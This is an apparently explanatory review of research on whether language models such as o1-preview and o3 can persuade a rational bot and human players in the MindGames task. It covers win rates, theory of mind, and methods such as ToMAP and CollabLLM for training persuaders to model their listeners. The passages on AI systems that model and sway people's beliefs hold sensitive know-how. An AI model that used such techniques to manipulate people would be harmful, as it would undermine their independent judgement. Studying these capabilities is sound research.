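| What the persuader has disclosed | Scores for A, B and C if the target likes safety | Choice | Scores for A, B and C if the target dislikes safety | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 1 | C | 0, 0, 1 | C |
| A raises safety, and C lowers it | 1, 0, 0 | A | −1, 0, 2 | C |
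| All four missing facts | 1, 2, 0 | B | −1, 0, 2 | C |

The target that likes safety switches to A only when it knows both winning facts. If it learns only that A raises safety, A and C tie at 1 and it stays with C. If it learns only that C lowers safety, all three proposals tie at 0 and it still stays with C. A persuader who reveals both facts but adds that B raises safety and speed fails, because B then scores 2 and beats A.

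The two facts that won over the first target make A look worse and C look better to the target that dislikes safety. A real game would not pair this second target with these proposals, because no selection of facts could persuade it to choose A. But the two targets have the same first choice, so a persuader in HIDDEN that sees only that choice cannot tell them apart without asking what the target likes.

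The persuader does not strictly have to ask what the target knows. If it has learned only the target's values, it can mention everything about A that the target would count as good, everything about B and C that the target would count as bad, and nothing else. Each of these facts either helps A or hurts a rival, so if any selection of facts can win the game, this one will. The target may already know some of the facts, but repeating them does no harm. Moore and colleagues say that winning consistently requires asking about both knowledge and values, but under the rules of the game, it would be enough to ask one question about values and choose facts this way.

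### How often luck would win

A persuader that discloses facts at random wins far fewer than a third of the games, even though there are only three proposals, because the target starts out preferring the wrong proposal and disclosing too many facts will make it choose another wrong one. Moore and colleagues calculated this persuader's chances. In each of *n* steps, it picks one of the nine facts, possibly one it has already picked. Two of the nine are winning facts, two are losing facts, and five make no difference. The persuader succeeds if it discloses both winning facts and neither of the losing ones.

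Seven of the nine facts are safe, so the probability that it avoids the losing facts in all *n* steps is (7/9)^n. If it does avoid them, then each step was a random pick from the seven safe facts. The probability that it never picked the first winning fact is (6/7)^n, and it is the same for the second. Subtracting both of these from 1 counts the cases in which it missed both winning facts twice, so their probability, (5/7)^n, has to be added back once. The two parts multiply to give

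P = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

With two disclosures, P is about 2.5%. It rises as the persuader becomes more likely to have mentioned both winning facts, and peaks at 7.5% with six disclosures. It then falls as the losing facts become hard to avoid, and is below 1% with twenty disclosures.

The formula is slightly too strict for the illustration above because it assumes that persuasion fails if the target learns either fact about B. If the target has already switched to A and then learns only that B raises safety, B ties with A and the target stays with A. Moore and colleagues allowed for some error by testing players against a rate of 10%. They also note in their 2026 study that the baseline covers only random disclosure. A persuader with a fixed habit, such as always praising its own proposal and attacking the target's favourite, might beat 10% without learning anything about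 the target.

### People and models against the bot

In the first study, published in 2025, 124 people played up to five games each, for a total of 202 games in HIDDEN and 199 in REVEALED. They did not know whether the other player was a person or a program, and they earned an extra dollar for every win. Several language models played the same games. The main one was o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. In the second study, Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with the April 2025 version of o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, and compared its play with the same human games.

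| Persuader | Games won in HIDDEN | Games won in REVEALED |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | Not significantly above 10% | 78% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 6% | 65% |

People won 29% of their games in HIDDEN, well above chance. Seeing the target's knowledge and values in REVEALED did not help them. They won slightly fewer games there, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The two conditions were also run at different times, because an error forced the researchers to rerun REVEALED later. Individual results varied widely, from people who never won to people who won every game they played.

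The models show the opposite pattern. In REVEALED, o1-preview won more than three times as often as people did. In HIDDEN, its score was not significantly better than the 10% expected by chance (p = 0.133). The exact HIDDEN score is unclear because Moore and colleagues put it both 11 points below the human score, which implies 18%, and 68 points below the model's own REVEALED score, which implies 10%.

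The results for o3 were similar but weaker in both conditions. An early abstract of the second study described performance in HIDDEN as below chance, but Moore and colleagues now describe it as no better than chance. The later wording fits the data better, since 6% is close to the 7.5% that random disclosure can reach and is not significantly below 10% (p = 0.078).

Reasoning training seems to help only in REVEALED. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, won about 70% of its games in that condition, while GPT-4o and two Llama models, which don't have this training, won 20% or less. In HIDDEN, all of them did about as badly as o1-preview. Long reasoning therefore helped the models work out which facts to disclose when they could see what the target knew and wanted, but it did not lead them to find this out when they couldn't.

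All of these models are now old, and no MindGames results seem to have appeared for a model released in 2026. The closest later test, in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), measures a different skill, creating beliefs in others through planning and action. It is therefore unknown whether current models would still fail in HIDDEN.

### What the persuaders wrote

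The messages show how o1-preview lost games in HIDDEN. It disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, before it could have learned anything about the target, while people disclosed 0.5. People used the first message mainly for questions, asking about an average of one of the target's values and 1.7 of the facts the target might know. The model asked about 0.6 of each.

People improved as the conversation went on. None had persuaded the target after one message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models' success rate hardly changed with the number of messages, so they seem to have gained little from the seven messages after the first.

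A persuader that discloses too much ends up in what Moore and colleagues call a sink state, where the target knows enough to see which proposal is best for it and nothing the persuader adds can change its choice. This happened to o1-preview in about an eighth of its HIDDEN games and almost never in REVEALED. But the model lost at least four fifths of its HIDDEN games, so saying too much cannot explain most of the losses. In the other losses, the target could still have changed its mind, but the model never gave it the right combination of facts.

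For o3, the second study gives averages over whole games.

| Persuader and condition | Appeals per game | Disclosures per game |
|---|---|---|
| People, HIDDEN | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3, HIDDEN | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People, REVEALED | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3, REVEALED | 3.3 | 4.0 |

o3 did ask questions in HIDDEN. It made about three quarters as many appeals as people did, but won about a fifth as often. It differed more from people in how much it disclosed, with 5.3 disclosures per game, more than twice the human figure.

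The formula for random disclosure can be used to estimate how well each side chose its facts. Five or six random disclosures would win about 7.4% or 7.5% of games, and o3 won 6%. Two or three would win between 2.5% and 4.9%, and people won 29%. The comparison is only approximate because it uses averages, and games varied a lot. But o3 did no better than if it had picked facts at random, while people won roughly six to twelve times as often as random choice would predict. Many of them must have been choosing facts to suit the target, or at least following a habit that worked much better than chance.

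One of o3's lost games, which Moore and colleagues print in full, shows how questions can fail to help. The theme is AI policy, and o3 is promoting proposal A to a target played by a bot. In its first message, o3 praises A for increasing development speed and public trust, and criticises proposals B and C for slowing development or damaging trust. It repeats this twice. It doesn't ask whether the target likes speed and trust until the fourth message, and the target dislikes both. In the fifth, o3 argues that faster progress is good anyway, which has no effect. In the sixth, it discloses that A lowers safety while B and C raise it, and asks how the target feels about safety, which the target also dislikes.

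By this time o3 can no longer win, because no remaining fact could put A ahead of B. The target dislikes all three attributes, so A gains a point for lowering safety and loses two for raising speed and trust, for a total of −1. B gains a point for lowering speed and loses one for raising safety, for a total of 0. In its last two messages, o3 claims that the effect on safety is about ten units and the effects on speed and trust only about three, and calculates from this that A is best, but the game has no effect sizes, only "increase", "decrease" and "no effect". By the end, o3 had learned the target's values and was using them in its calculation, but it had already disclosed the facts that, given those values, hurt its case.

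In a HIDDEN game on education policy that a human won, the person began by asking what the target was choosing, and then what it liked and disliked. It was choosing C, and it disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. The person's next message was muddled, because it pointed out that A increases student achievement, which is a drawback for this target. The person then told the target that choosing C was "against what you like", because C increases economic competitiveness and A decreases it. Those two facts were enough to make the target switch to A. The person never asked what the target knew, which fits the point that knowing its values can be enough. The target's answer about its values clearly shaped what the person said next, so the person was not asking merely out of habit.

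The counts of appeals and disclosures are not exact, because they depend on GPT-4o's labels. In the game that o3 lost, its third message ends by asking whether there are any questions before they "lock it in". The bot answered by listing its preferences, so GPT-4o had apparently mistaken an offer to take questions for a question about what the target wanted. The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with one person's judgements of 74 messages from their three experiments. The two agreed on whether a message contained an appeal for 95% of the messages, and on whether it contained a disclosure for 89%. In all eight disagreements about disclosures, the person saw one and GPT-4o did not. Missed disclosures affect the game as well as the statistics, because the bot doesn't learn a fact that GPT-4o has overlooked.

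The first study also used a broader measure, the share of games in which a persuader asked about everything the target knew and valued. People did this in about 40% of their games, and the models did it in 0% to 23%. The measure is generous because it counts a question like "What is your top choice?" as asking about everything. The target's choice depends on both its knowledge and its values, but the answer reveals neither directly. Without such questions, the figures are much lower for everyone, but people still score well above the models.

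### Two kinds of theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues think that people and o3 have different styles of theory of mind. On their account, people have a causal model of the target. They notice that they don't know what the target believes and wants, ask questions to find out, and then disclose a few well-chosen facts. o3's theory of mind may be only associative. That would be enough in REVEALED, where the persuader can see everything relevant and only has to match the facts to the target's preferences. It would fail in HIDDEN, where the persuader has to realise that information is missing.

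Before testing o3, the researchers predicted that a player with a causal model should do well in HIDDEN and gain little from REVEALED, while a player that only uses visible information should gain a lot. The human scores fit the first prediction and o3's fit the second, and the difference between their gains is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

However, people gained nothing from REVEALED partly because they did badly in it. Someone who can model the target and is also shown its knowledge and values should win most games, yet people lost 78% of them, so something else was holding them back. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble taking in the instructions, and a player may have to keep track of as many as seventeen pieces of information. Many people in REVEALED also kept asking for information that was already on their screens. The small gap between the two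 human scores is therefore poor evidence of a causal model. Their 29% in HIDDEN is better evidence, particularly as they reached it with so few disclosures.

Moore and colleagues are also only partly right that o3 is not very sensitive to what it knows about the target. They note that its behaviour changed less between the conditions than people's did, which is true of appeals but not of disclosures. In HIDDEN, appeals rose by 2.7 per game for people and by 1.4 for o3. But when o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it disclosed 1.3 fewer facts per game, while people disclosed about the same number. A persuader that ignored what it knew about the target could hardly have won 65% of its games in REVEALED, where it had to avoid the facts that favour B.

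Winning in REVEALED does not show that o3 reasons about beliefs as causes, since the recipe of mentioning only what helps A or hurts its rivals would work just as well. Even a perfect score in HIDDEN would not show this, because a player could ask one question about values at the start and then follow the same recipe without ever considering what the target believes.

The reasoning models, especially o1-preview, were good at what comes after that question, but they failed to ask it before they started to argue. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this failure does not settle what kind of model o3 has of its listener, because it could also come from trouble with planning several steps ahead or with a partner as unhelpful as the bot.

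## Does a failure to ask show a failure to model the listener?

When models such as o1-preview and o3 don't ask about the target's beliefs and values in the HIDDEN games, they may have no causal model of the target, or they may be able to reason about its beliefs and values but not be in the habit of asking about them. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes without asking about symptoms may not realise that her patients know things she doesn't, or she may be excellent at diagnosis once she has the facts but be in the habit of prescribing straight away.

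### A missing model or a missing habit

Moore and colleagues favour the explanation that players who fail to ask lack a model of the target. They argue that asking the right questions, though it may seem trivial, is essential to theory of mind because it implies an accurate model of how the target makes choices. Someone with such a model knows that the choice depends on what the target knows and likes, so she can tell when she lacks information about either. The instructions gave players a chance to work this out but never mentioned asking questions, and many people asked anyway.

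In one HIDDEN game, about AI policy, o1-preview won without needing to ask what the bot valued. The facts in its first two messages happened to be enough to move the bot to proposal A. Not knowing this, o1-preview kept arguing for A. In its fifth message it wrote, "I understand that public trust is important to you," though the bot had not said so and in fact disliked public trust. o1-preview didn't ask what the bot valued until its seventh message. Moore and colleagues think that most of o1-preview's wins in HIDDEN happened by chance in this way.

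The end of the same game supports the explanation that o1-preview lacked the habit of asking. Once the bot had said that it disliked all three attributes, o1-preview correctly presented A's effect on trust as an advantage and its effect on speed as a drawback. It could fit facts to the bot's values once it had them, as its success in REVEALED also suggests. In their later study, Moore and colleagues divide the game into eliciting information about the target and computing which facts will change its choice. They conclude that o3 is good at computing and bad at eliciting.

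The disagreement is partly about what counts as theory of mind. If a model wins easily once someone tells it to ask, one could say that it had the ability all along, or that whoever told it to ask did the part of the task that HIDDEN tests. But a failure to ask is weak evidence that a speaker has no model of the listener. A lecturer may know that her students have different gaps in their knowledge and still talk for an hour without asking about them.

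### Four changes to the game

In the 2025 study, Moore and colleagues changed the HIDDEN game in four ways to look for the source of the failure. Models played 20 games of each version, and no people played them.

In one version, the model received a hint that it might ask what the target liked and knew, along with sample questions and a promise of truthful answers. In another, the model first read a complete sample game in which the persuader asks about the target and then discloses only what is needed. The sample had the same theme as the model's own game but different values and facts.

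A third version replaced conversation with a form. On each turn, the model could ask about the target's values, knowledge or ranking of the proposals, and it could also disclose facts. Moore and colleagues describe this as a choice between asking and disclosing, but the instructions allowed both in the same turn.

The last version removed the other player. The model took the role of a scientist who needed approval from an automated screening system for experiments with rare metals, and the instructions avoided words such as "think" and "believe".

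| Version of HIDDEN | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o and two Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint to ask | Asked more, won no more | No change | Asked more, won no more |
| Sample game | Asked more, won 60% | No change | Asked more, won no more |
| Form | Asked more, won 80% | Asked more, won more | Asked more, won no more |
| Screening system | Asked more, no reported gain in wins | No change | Asked more, won no more |

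For comparison, Moore and colleagues put o1-preview's success rate in the standard version at about 20%. "Asked more" means that, in a larger share of its games, it asked about everything the target knew and valued.

The form provides the best evidence that the failure to ask comes from a missing habit. With it, o1-preview won about as often as when it could see the target's knowledge and values, so it could collect and use this information. But besides encouraging questions, the form explained what the answers would look like and how the target breaks ties, and GPT-4o no longer had to interpret the messages. A model filling in a form also discloses only the facts it lists, whereas in conversation it can reveal a fact unintentionally while making an argument.

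The hint made o1-preview ask more questions but did not make it win more, which a missing habit of asking cannot easily explain. The sample game may have worked better because it also showed when to ask, since its persuader gets the answers before disclosing anything. o3's questions in HIDDEN did not help it either, and in the AI policy game it lost, it asked them only after making its case. Failing to wait for answers may have hurt these models as much as failing to ask.

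DeepSeek R1 had done well in REVEALED, so it could use information about the target, but neither the hint nor the sample game got it to ask for more. The form did, and R1 then won more games. This is also consistent with R1 lacking the habit of asking, though that habit would have to be hard to instil by instruction. The results for GPT-4o and the Llama models show that asking questions helps little by itself. In some versions these models asked about everything in up to 100% of their games, but they had also done badly in REVEALED, where they already had the answers.

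If o1-preview's difficulty were specific to minds, the model should have done better with the screening system. No such gain was reported, which suggests that it has more general trouble finding hidden information. However, the system still had goals and gaps in its information, so the model may have faced much the same problem.

Twenty games are enough to show that the sample game and the form helped o1-preview. At its original success rate of 20%, it would win 12 or more games out of 20 only about once in ten thousand tries. But 20 games are too few to show that the form helped more than the sample game, since the same underlying rate could easily produce both 12 and 16 wins. They are also too few to establish that the hint was useless. Even if the hint had doubled the success rate to 40%, the model would have fallen short of the eight wins needed for a statistically significant improvement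 about two times in five. Moore and colleagues report these versions only for the older models, not for o3.

### Explanations that do not involve minds

Moore and colleagues concede that the failure could have other causes, including difficulty with planning over several steps. A player has to recognise that the target may have different information and values, decide what to find out, ask for it, notice when it has enough and then choose which facts to disclose. A mistake at any of these steps can lose the game, and the REVEALED condition skips most of them. With the form, o1-preview could ask, take in the answers and disclose accordingly, but the form also reduced the planning needed by listing the possible moves, so poor planning remains a serious alternative explanation.

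Limited working memory is a better explanation of a failure to ask in people than in reasoning models. The conversation stays in the text a model reads before each message, and o1-preview and o3 did well in REVEALED, where they had more information to handle from the start.

The bot is also an unusually unhelpful partner. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation depends on cooperation, which leads people to volunteer whatever is relevant. Models have learned mostly from text by people who volunteer relevant information, which the bot doesn't do. The bot immediately gives its stock offer to answer questions if someone opens with "hello", but never gives it to a persuader that puts facts into every message. In the game o3 lost, the bot first made the offer after the fifth message.

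Errors in GPT-4o's labels could also matter. Its high overall agreement with the human rater overstates its accuracy, because most of the messages they compared contained no question and over half contained no disclosure. It missed 8 of the 34 messages in which the rater saw a disclosure, and 3 of the 17 in which the rater saw an appeal. When GPT-4o misses a question, the persuader gets no answer, so this kind of error hurts persuaders who ask.

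Even so, labelling errors can hardly explain most of the gap. People in HIDDEN depended on the same labels, and so did o3 in REVEALED, where it won most of its games. The errors would matter more if GPT-4o were especially likely to miss questions that a model places inside an argument, but Moore and colleagues do not give separate error rates for people and models. The game also cut off any model's message that ran over the length limit. In the game that o1-preview won, two messages break off in the middle of a closing question, although both seem to have been requests for agreement.

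### How training could discourage questions

Developers commonly train a language model on human ratings of its replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does little to encourage models to ask questions, because it mainly rewards the immediate reply. Suppose a user wants an article about optimism. A model that guesses the tone she has in mind can give her a draft straight away, while one that asks about it gives her nothing to read yet. Asking might lead to a better article two replies later, but a rater's score for the first reply doesn't include that benefit, so over many ratings the model learns to guess.

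A preference for long replies would also discourage questions, which are usually short. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have learned to associate length, or the amount of information it gives, with reward, without learning why it helps to find out about the other person. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues examined how OpenAI trained o1-preview or o3.

Such training could suppress questions even in a language model that can reason about what its user knows. It could also mean that the model never learned to notice gaps in its information about the user, because noticing them was never rewarded.

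### Training models to ask

Wu and colleagues tried to correct the incentive by rewarding each reply for how the whole conversation is likely to turn out:

reward for a reply = expected value of R(conversation so far + reply + later turns)

The reward R combines success at the user's goal with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is, and subtracts a penalty for length. To estimate the later turns, Wu and colleagues simulated the conversation a short way ahead, with another model playing a user who has a goal in mind. A question can now earn a high reward if the user's answer leads to a better result.

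They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in this way and tested it with simulated users on writing, programming and mathematics. The table compares one of the four trained versions with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask questions.

| Measure | Original model | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the one the user had in mind | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
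| Programming problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in the writing task, rated by a model | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best untrained version. This is a relative figure, and the trained version in the table gained between two and four points. Instructing the model to ask questions helped a little but also produced unnecessary ones. Interactivity rose most, but this is less informative than the task gains because the training directly rewarded engaging conversations.

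The benefit held for real users as well as simulated ones. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Wu and colleagues also say that the training generalises to other kinds of data. Training can therefore make a model's questions more useful, but the result does not show that the model understands its users' beliefs, because it could have learned which questions usually help with which requests. The users also wanted the model to succeed, while a persuader may face someone who doesn't want to be persuaded.

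### Giving a persuader a model of its opponent

A persuader might not need to ask if it could infer what its opponent thinks. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, added this ability to two small models of 3 billion parameters. The persuader first lists objections to its claim. A separate classifier then reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the opponent agrees with each objection, and the persuader receives these estimates before it writes. Han and colleagues added the classifier because prompting a model for the estimates did not work well enough, so the part of the system that tracks the opponent's attitudes is outside the language model.

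They trained the persuader by reinforcement learning against another language model, Qwen2.5-7B. If S is the opponent's agreement with the claim on a scale from 0 to 1, a message that raises agreement earns

reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before),

which is the share of the remaining disagreement that it removed. A message that lowers agreement earns a negative reward, scaled in a similar way. Because Han and colleagues found it hard to train on whole conversations, they rewarded each message separately. A question that changes nothing until the next message earns nothing, which is the problem that Wu and colleagues set out to solve.

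The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, over three sets of topics. All the opponents were language models, and the persuaders had trained only against Qwen2.5.

| Persuader | Against Qwen2.5 | Against Llama 3.1 | Against Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, trained without the opponent model | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, trained with it | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
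| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, trained without the opponent model | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama, trained with it | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Averaged over all the tests, the Qwen persuader with the opponent model did 39.4% better than GPT-4o, a much larger model. Against the opponent from training, the list of objections and the estimates added between four and five points to what ordinary training achieved. They helped less consistently against other opponents. The Qwen persuader did worse with them against Llama 3.1. Against Phi-4 they added almost six points, but this only brought it back to about where it had been before any training. These results don't show how the system would do against people.

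Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, improved a model's inferences without training it. They annotated 504 persuasive dialogues with the listener's attitude and beliefs at each turn and with the persuader's strategy. For a new conversation, their system retrieves similar cases from 404 of these dialogues and uses them to estimate whether the listener is unwilling, hesitant or willing, then what he believes, and then which strategy the persuader should use next. For attitude and strategy, it takes a weighted average of the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the retrieved cases.

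On the remaining 100 dialogues, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 50.4% to 72.8% for attitudes, from 38.6% to 54.6% for beliefs and from 21.4% to 39.8% for strategies. GPT-5 without the retrieved cases scored 71.6%, 21.8% and 22.8%. Some of the gain may come from learning how the annotators label things. In one dialogue, a man preparing for a job interview appreciates a friend's advice to study online privacy, but isn't sure it's relevant. The annotators labelled him unwilling, so GPT-5's answer of "hesitant" counted as wrong. The strategy score has a similar weakness, because it measures agreement with what the persuader did next, whether or not that worked. Questions make up only 4.79% of the strategies in these dialogues, so a system that learned to imitate the persuaders would seldom ask one.

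Ma and colleagues also had six volunteers talk to the system and to GPT-5. Raters judged the system better at identifying what the volunteer was thinking in 55% of comparisons, and GPT-5 better in 26%. They judged the system more persuasive in 43% and GPT-5 more persuasive in 26%. The system's advantage was smallest in conversations that called for empathy, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its stored dialogues being mainly about products and community activities. A system that depends on having seen similar cases fits the associative account well, even though it labels what it retrieves as beliefs and desires.

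None of these studies tested its system on MindGames. A useful experiment would train a model to ask questions in ordinary tasks such as writing and programming, then have it play HIDDEN without a hint or a form. If it asked before arguing and won about as often as in REVEALED, that would suggest it had failed earlier because it lacked the habit of asking. If it asked and still lost, while continuing to win in REVEALED, its difficulty would be in deciding what to ask or what to hold back until it had the answers.

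## How did o3 persuade people without asking what they knew?

The rational bot volunteers no information, ignores rhetoric and keeps its first choice when two proposals tie. Most people behave differently, so a model that cannot persuade the bot might still persuade a person. Moore and colleagues tested this in two more experiments. People took over the bot's role, and either o3 or another person tried to persuade them. o3 asked these people almost nothing about what they knew or valued, but it won far more often than it had against the bot.

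### People in place of the bot

In Experiment 2, each target read a list of values to adopt, for example liking safety, disliking development speed and feeling indifferent about public trust. They also saw the facts that the bot would have known. They could earn a dollar for choosing the best proposal under those values, and the instructions read, "You should listen to the other player to help make your choice." They learned only afterwards whether the other player was a person or o3.

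Each of the 152 participants was either a persuader, a target for a human persuader or a target for o3. Before reading any messages, targets said which proposal they would choose. Moore and colleagues excluded a game if the target's choice was not the best one given what they knew, since the target did not seem to be following the assigned values.

In Experiment 3, which had 79 participants, targets used their own values. They first answered a survey about whether they wanted each attribute to increase, decrease or stay the same. The researchers turned the answers into likes, dislikes and indifference, and looked for a game that matched them. A persuader could now also try to change what the target cared about.

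| Persuader | Experiment 2, HIDDEN | Experiment 2, REVEALED | Experiment 3, HIDDEN | Experiment 3, REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% of 44 games | 35% of 62 games | 37% of 57 games | 54% of 48 games |
| o3 | 51% of 43 games | 66% of 35 games | 43% of 23 games | 94% of 18 games |

o3 scored higher than people in all four comparisons, but only its leads in REVEALED were statistically significant (p = 0.005 in Experiment 2 and p = 0.013 in Experiment 3). Its leads in HIDDEN could be due to chance (p = 0.103 and p = 0.582). An abstract that Moore and colleagues published in February 2026 claimed that language models outperformed people "across all conditions". The revised abstract names only o3 and limits the claim of a significant lead to REVEALED.

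All the scores in HIDDEN are well above 7.5%, the best that random disclosure can achieve against the bot. But 7.5% is a low baseline for human targets, who would choose the persuader's proposal a third of the time if they picked one of the three at random at the end. Human persuaders won about that often in Experiment 2. The experiment had no control group of targets who chose twice without anyone trying to persuade them, so it is hard to tell how many of those wins were due to persuasion. Random choice is a less likely explanation for o3's 51% and 66%.

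### Small samples and many exclusions

In the HIDDEN condition of Experiment 2, o3 led by 17 percentage points with a margin of error of about 20, so the true lead could be zero or more than 35 points. The uncertainty is even greater because each participant played several games. The 94% in Experiment 3 is 17 wins in 18 games. Moore and colleagues also report 38 games for this condition, but that count seems to include unfinished games, and no number of wins out of 38 gives the reported 94.44%.

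The rule about first choices removed between 39% and 56% of the finished games in each condition of Experiment 2, and between 45% and 78% in Experiment 3. A target who made the first choice at random would fail the rule about two thirds of the time. In the Experiment 3 games with o3, targets failed it three quarters of the time, so the survey was a poor guide to what these people would choose. Targets of human persuaders failed it about half the time. o3's messages in a game cannot have affected a choice the target made before reading them. But each target played up to five games, so a few unusual participants could have caused much of the difference.

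Moore and colleagues repeated their tests with all the finished games included. They also corrected for running several tests, because each extra test raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, with the corrected value in brackets.

| Comparison | With exclusions | All finished games |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, o3 and people in HIDDEN | 0.103 (0.411) | 0.048 (0.192) |
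| Experiment 2, o3 and people in REVEALED | 0.005 (0.025) | 0.001 (0.005) |
| Experiment 3, o3 and people in HIDDEN | 0.582 (0.582) | 0.007 (0.028) |
| Experiment 3, o3 and people in REVEALED | 0.013 (0.051) | below 0.001 (below 0.001) |
| Experiment 3, o3 in HIDDEN and in REVEALED | 0.005 (0.027) | 0.127 (0.381) |

o3's lead in the REVEALED condition of Experiment 2 is significant on every version of the test, and its lead in the REVEALED condition of Experiment 3 nearly is. The other results depend on who is included. With all finished games, o3 also beat people significantly in the HIDDEN condition of Experiment 3, but it no longer gained significantly from seeing the target's values and knowledge. Neither version is clearly the right one. The exclusions remove people who may have misunderstood the task, but they leave very few games.

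o3 won 6% of its HIDDEN games against the bot and roughly half against people, and this difference remains under any choice of exclusions or corrections.

### What the bot would have chosen

People might have been easier to persuade because they gave o3 the information it needed to choose the right facts. To check this, Moore and colleagues calculated which proposal the bot would have picked after each conversation, given the target's values, what the target already knew, and the facts the persuader had disclosed.

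| Persuader and condition | Target chose the persuader's proposal | Bot would have chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| People, Experiment 2 HIDDEN | 34% | 2% |
| People, Experiment 2 REVEALED | 35% | 0% |
| o3, Experiment 2 HIDDEN | 51% | 2% |
| o3, Experiment 2 REVEALED | 66% | 17% |
| People, Experiment 3, both conditions | 45% | 4% |
| o3, Experiment 3, both conditions | 66% | 12% |

In the HIDDEN condition of Experiment 2, o3 won 22 games, but the facts it gave would have persuaded the bot in only about one. Human persuaders won 15 games, and their facts would also have persuaded the bot in only about one. The human result is surprising because people playing against the actual bot had won 29% of their games. Moore and colleagues think that people reason about a target's beliefs and desires only when nothing easier will work. Consistent with this, people made 6.1 appeals (questions to the target)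 per HIDDEN game against the bot, but only 1.3 against human targets in Experiment 3.

A persuader can score low on this measure even if it is able to choose the right facts. If a target agrees after two messages, the persuader has no reason to disclose more, whereas the bot would have held out and made it keep trying. o3 won 65% of its REVEALED games when it actually faced the bot. In the REVEALED condition of Experiment 2, it had the same kind of information about its target, but its messages would have won over the bot only 17% of the time. o3 could still match facts to values, but the people it was talking to could be persuaded in other ways.

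GPT-4o overlooks some disclosures that a human target has read, which also makes the score somewhat too low. But these errors can explain little of the gap. Even if they had caused half of the conversations that would have persuaded the bot to be scored as failures, correcting them would raise the score in HIDDEN only from 2% to 4%.

### Targets who volunteer information

The bot breaks what Grice called the cooperative principle, the assumption that everyone in a conversation is trying to serve its shared purpose. People who follow the principle volunteer what is relevant and assume that what they hear is meant to help. The targets in these experiments mostly followed it, and they had good reason to, since they had been told to listen and the other player knew things that could earn them a dollar.

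Some targets gave away their values through their questions, for example by asking which option would bring the greatest environmental benefits. In an Experiment 3 game about ocean energy, a target told o3, without being asked, that the health of the oceans was the most important thing. o3 answered, "Then B is your ally," and described how B would help marine life. o3 could already see this target's survey answers, but a remark like this would have been just as useful in HIDDEN.

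Across the experiments, persuaders asked fewer questions when their targets were people but got about as much information from them, and o3 got more in HIDDEN. Moore and colleagues suggest that helpful targets turn HIDDEN into something like REVEALED. That would benefit o3 more than people, because o3 was weak at asking questions. It would also explain why human persuaders did not score much higher when they could see everything from the start.

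But volunteered information cannot be the main explanation, as Moore and colleagues point out. If o3 had used what people told it to pick the two winning facts, those facts would also have persuaded the bot, but in HIDDEN the facts o3 chose almost never would have. o3 either made little use of what it learned or used it for something other than choosing facts.

### Ties and shared interests

The bot always breaks ties against the persuader. The experimenters gave human targets no such rule, so a person who finds A and C equally good may well go along with a persuader who obviously wants A.

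In 61% of the games in Experiment 2, the target chose the proposal the bot would have chosen. In another 20%, the two choices differed but scored equally on the facts the target had. In the remaining 19%, the target's choice was better than the bot's when judged by all nine facts, and the bot's choice was almost never the better one.

These figures account for nearly all of the extra success against people. Persuaders won 82 of the 184 games, and would have won about eight against the bot. The difference is 40% of the games, and targets disagreed with the bot in 39%, so almost every disagreement must have been a win for the persuader. About half of these wins came from ties.

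In the invented game from earlier, how the target settles a tie can decide whether the persuader wins. If the target that likes safety learns only that A raises safety, A and C tie. The bot then stays with C, but a target who settles every tie in the persuader's favour switches to A. Against such a target, a persuader who disclosed facts at random would win 35% of the time with two disclosures and 47% with five. Against the bot, the formula for random disclosure gives 2.5% and 7.4%.

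In the HIDDEN condition of Experiment 2, people averaged 1.9 disclosures and won 34% of their games, while o3 averaged 4.4 and won 51%. A persuader who picks facts blindly could also win close to half of the time if the target is obliging enough. The close match with o3's win rate is partly a coincidence, because this is a single invented game and real targets won't always break ties in the persuader's favour.

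The 19% of games in which the target chose better than the bot are harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues conclude from them that o3's success was not due to human error. They explain that some games contained a proposal that suited both players better than the target's first choice. In fact, the rules guarantee that switching from C to A never leaves the target worse off, at least when the game matches the target's values. This follows from three features of the game:

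1. Once the target knows the two winning facts, A is ahead of both B and C. Scores are whole numbers, so it leads each of them by at least one point.
2. The two facts still missing must put B ahead of A. B therefore has to gain at least two points on A. Each fact changes one score by at most one point, so both facts must be about A or B, and C's score stays the same.
3. If both facts raise B, A stays ahead of C. If one raises B and the other lowers A, A falls by one point and is at worst level with C. If both lower A, then B doesn't move and must already be ahead of C. A was ahead of B, so it led C by at least two points and is again at worst level with it.

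A target who gave in to the persuader without thinking would therefore look as sensible as one who had weighed the evidence. Only B was better than A, and targets seem to have rarely chosen it. Their average bonus was nine cents, when a single correct choice would have earned a dollar. So the persuaders did most targets no harm because of how the game was designed.

### New values and invented facts

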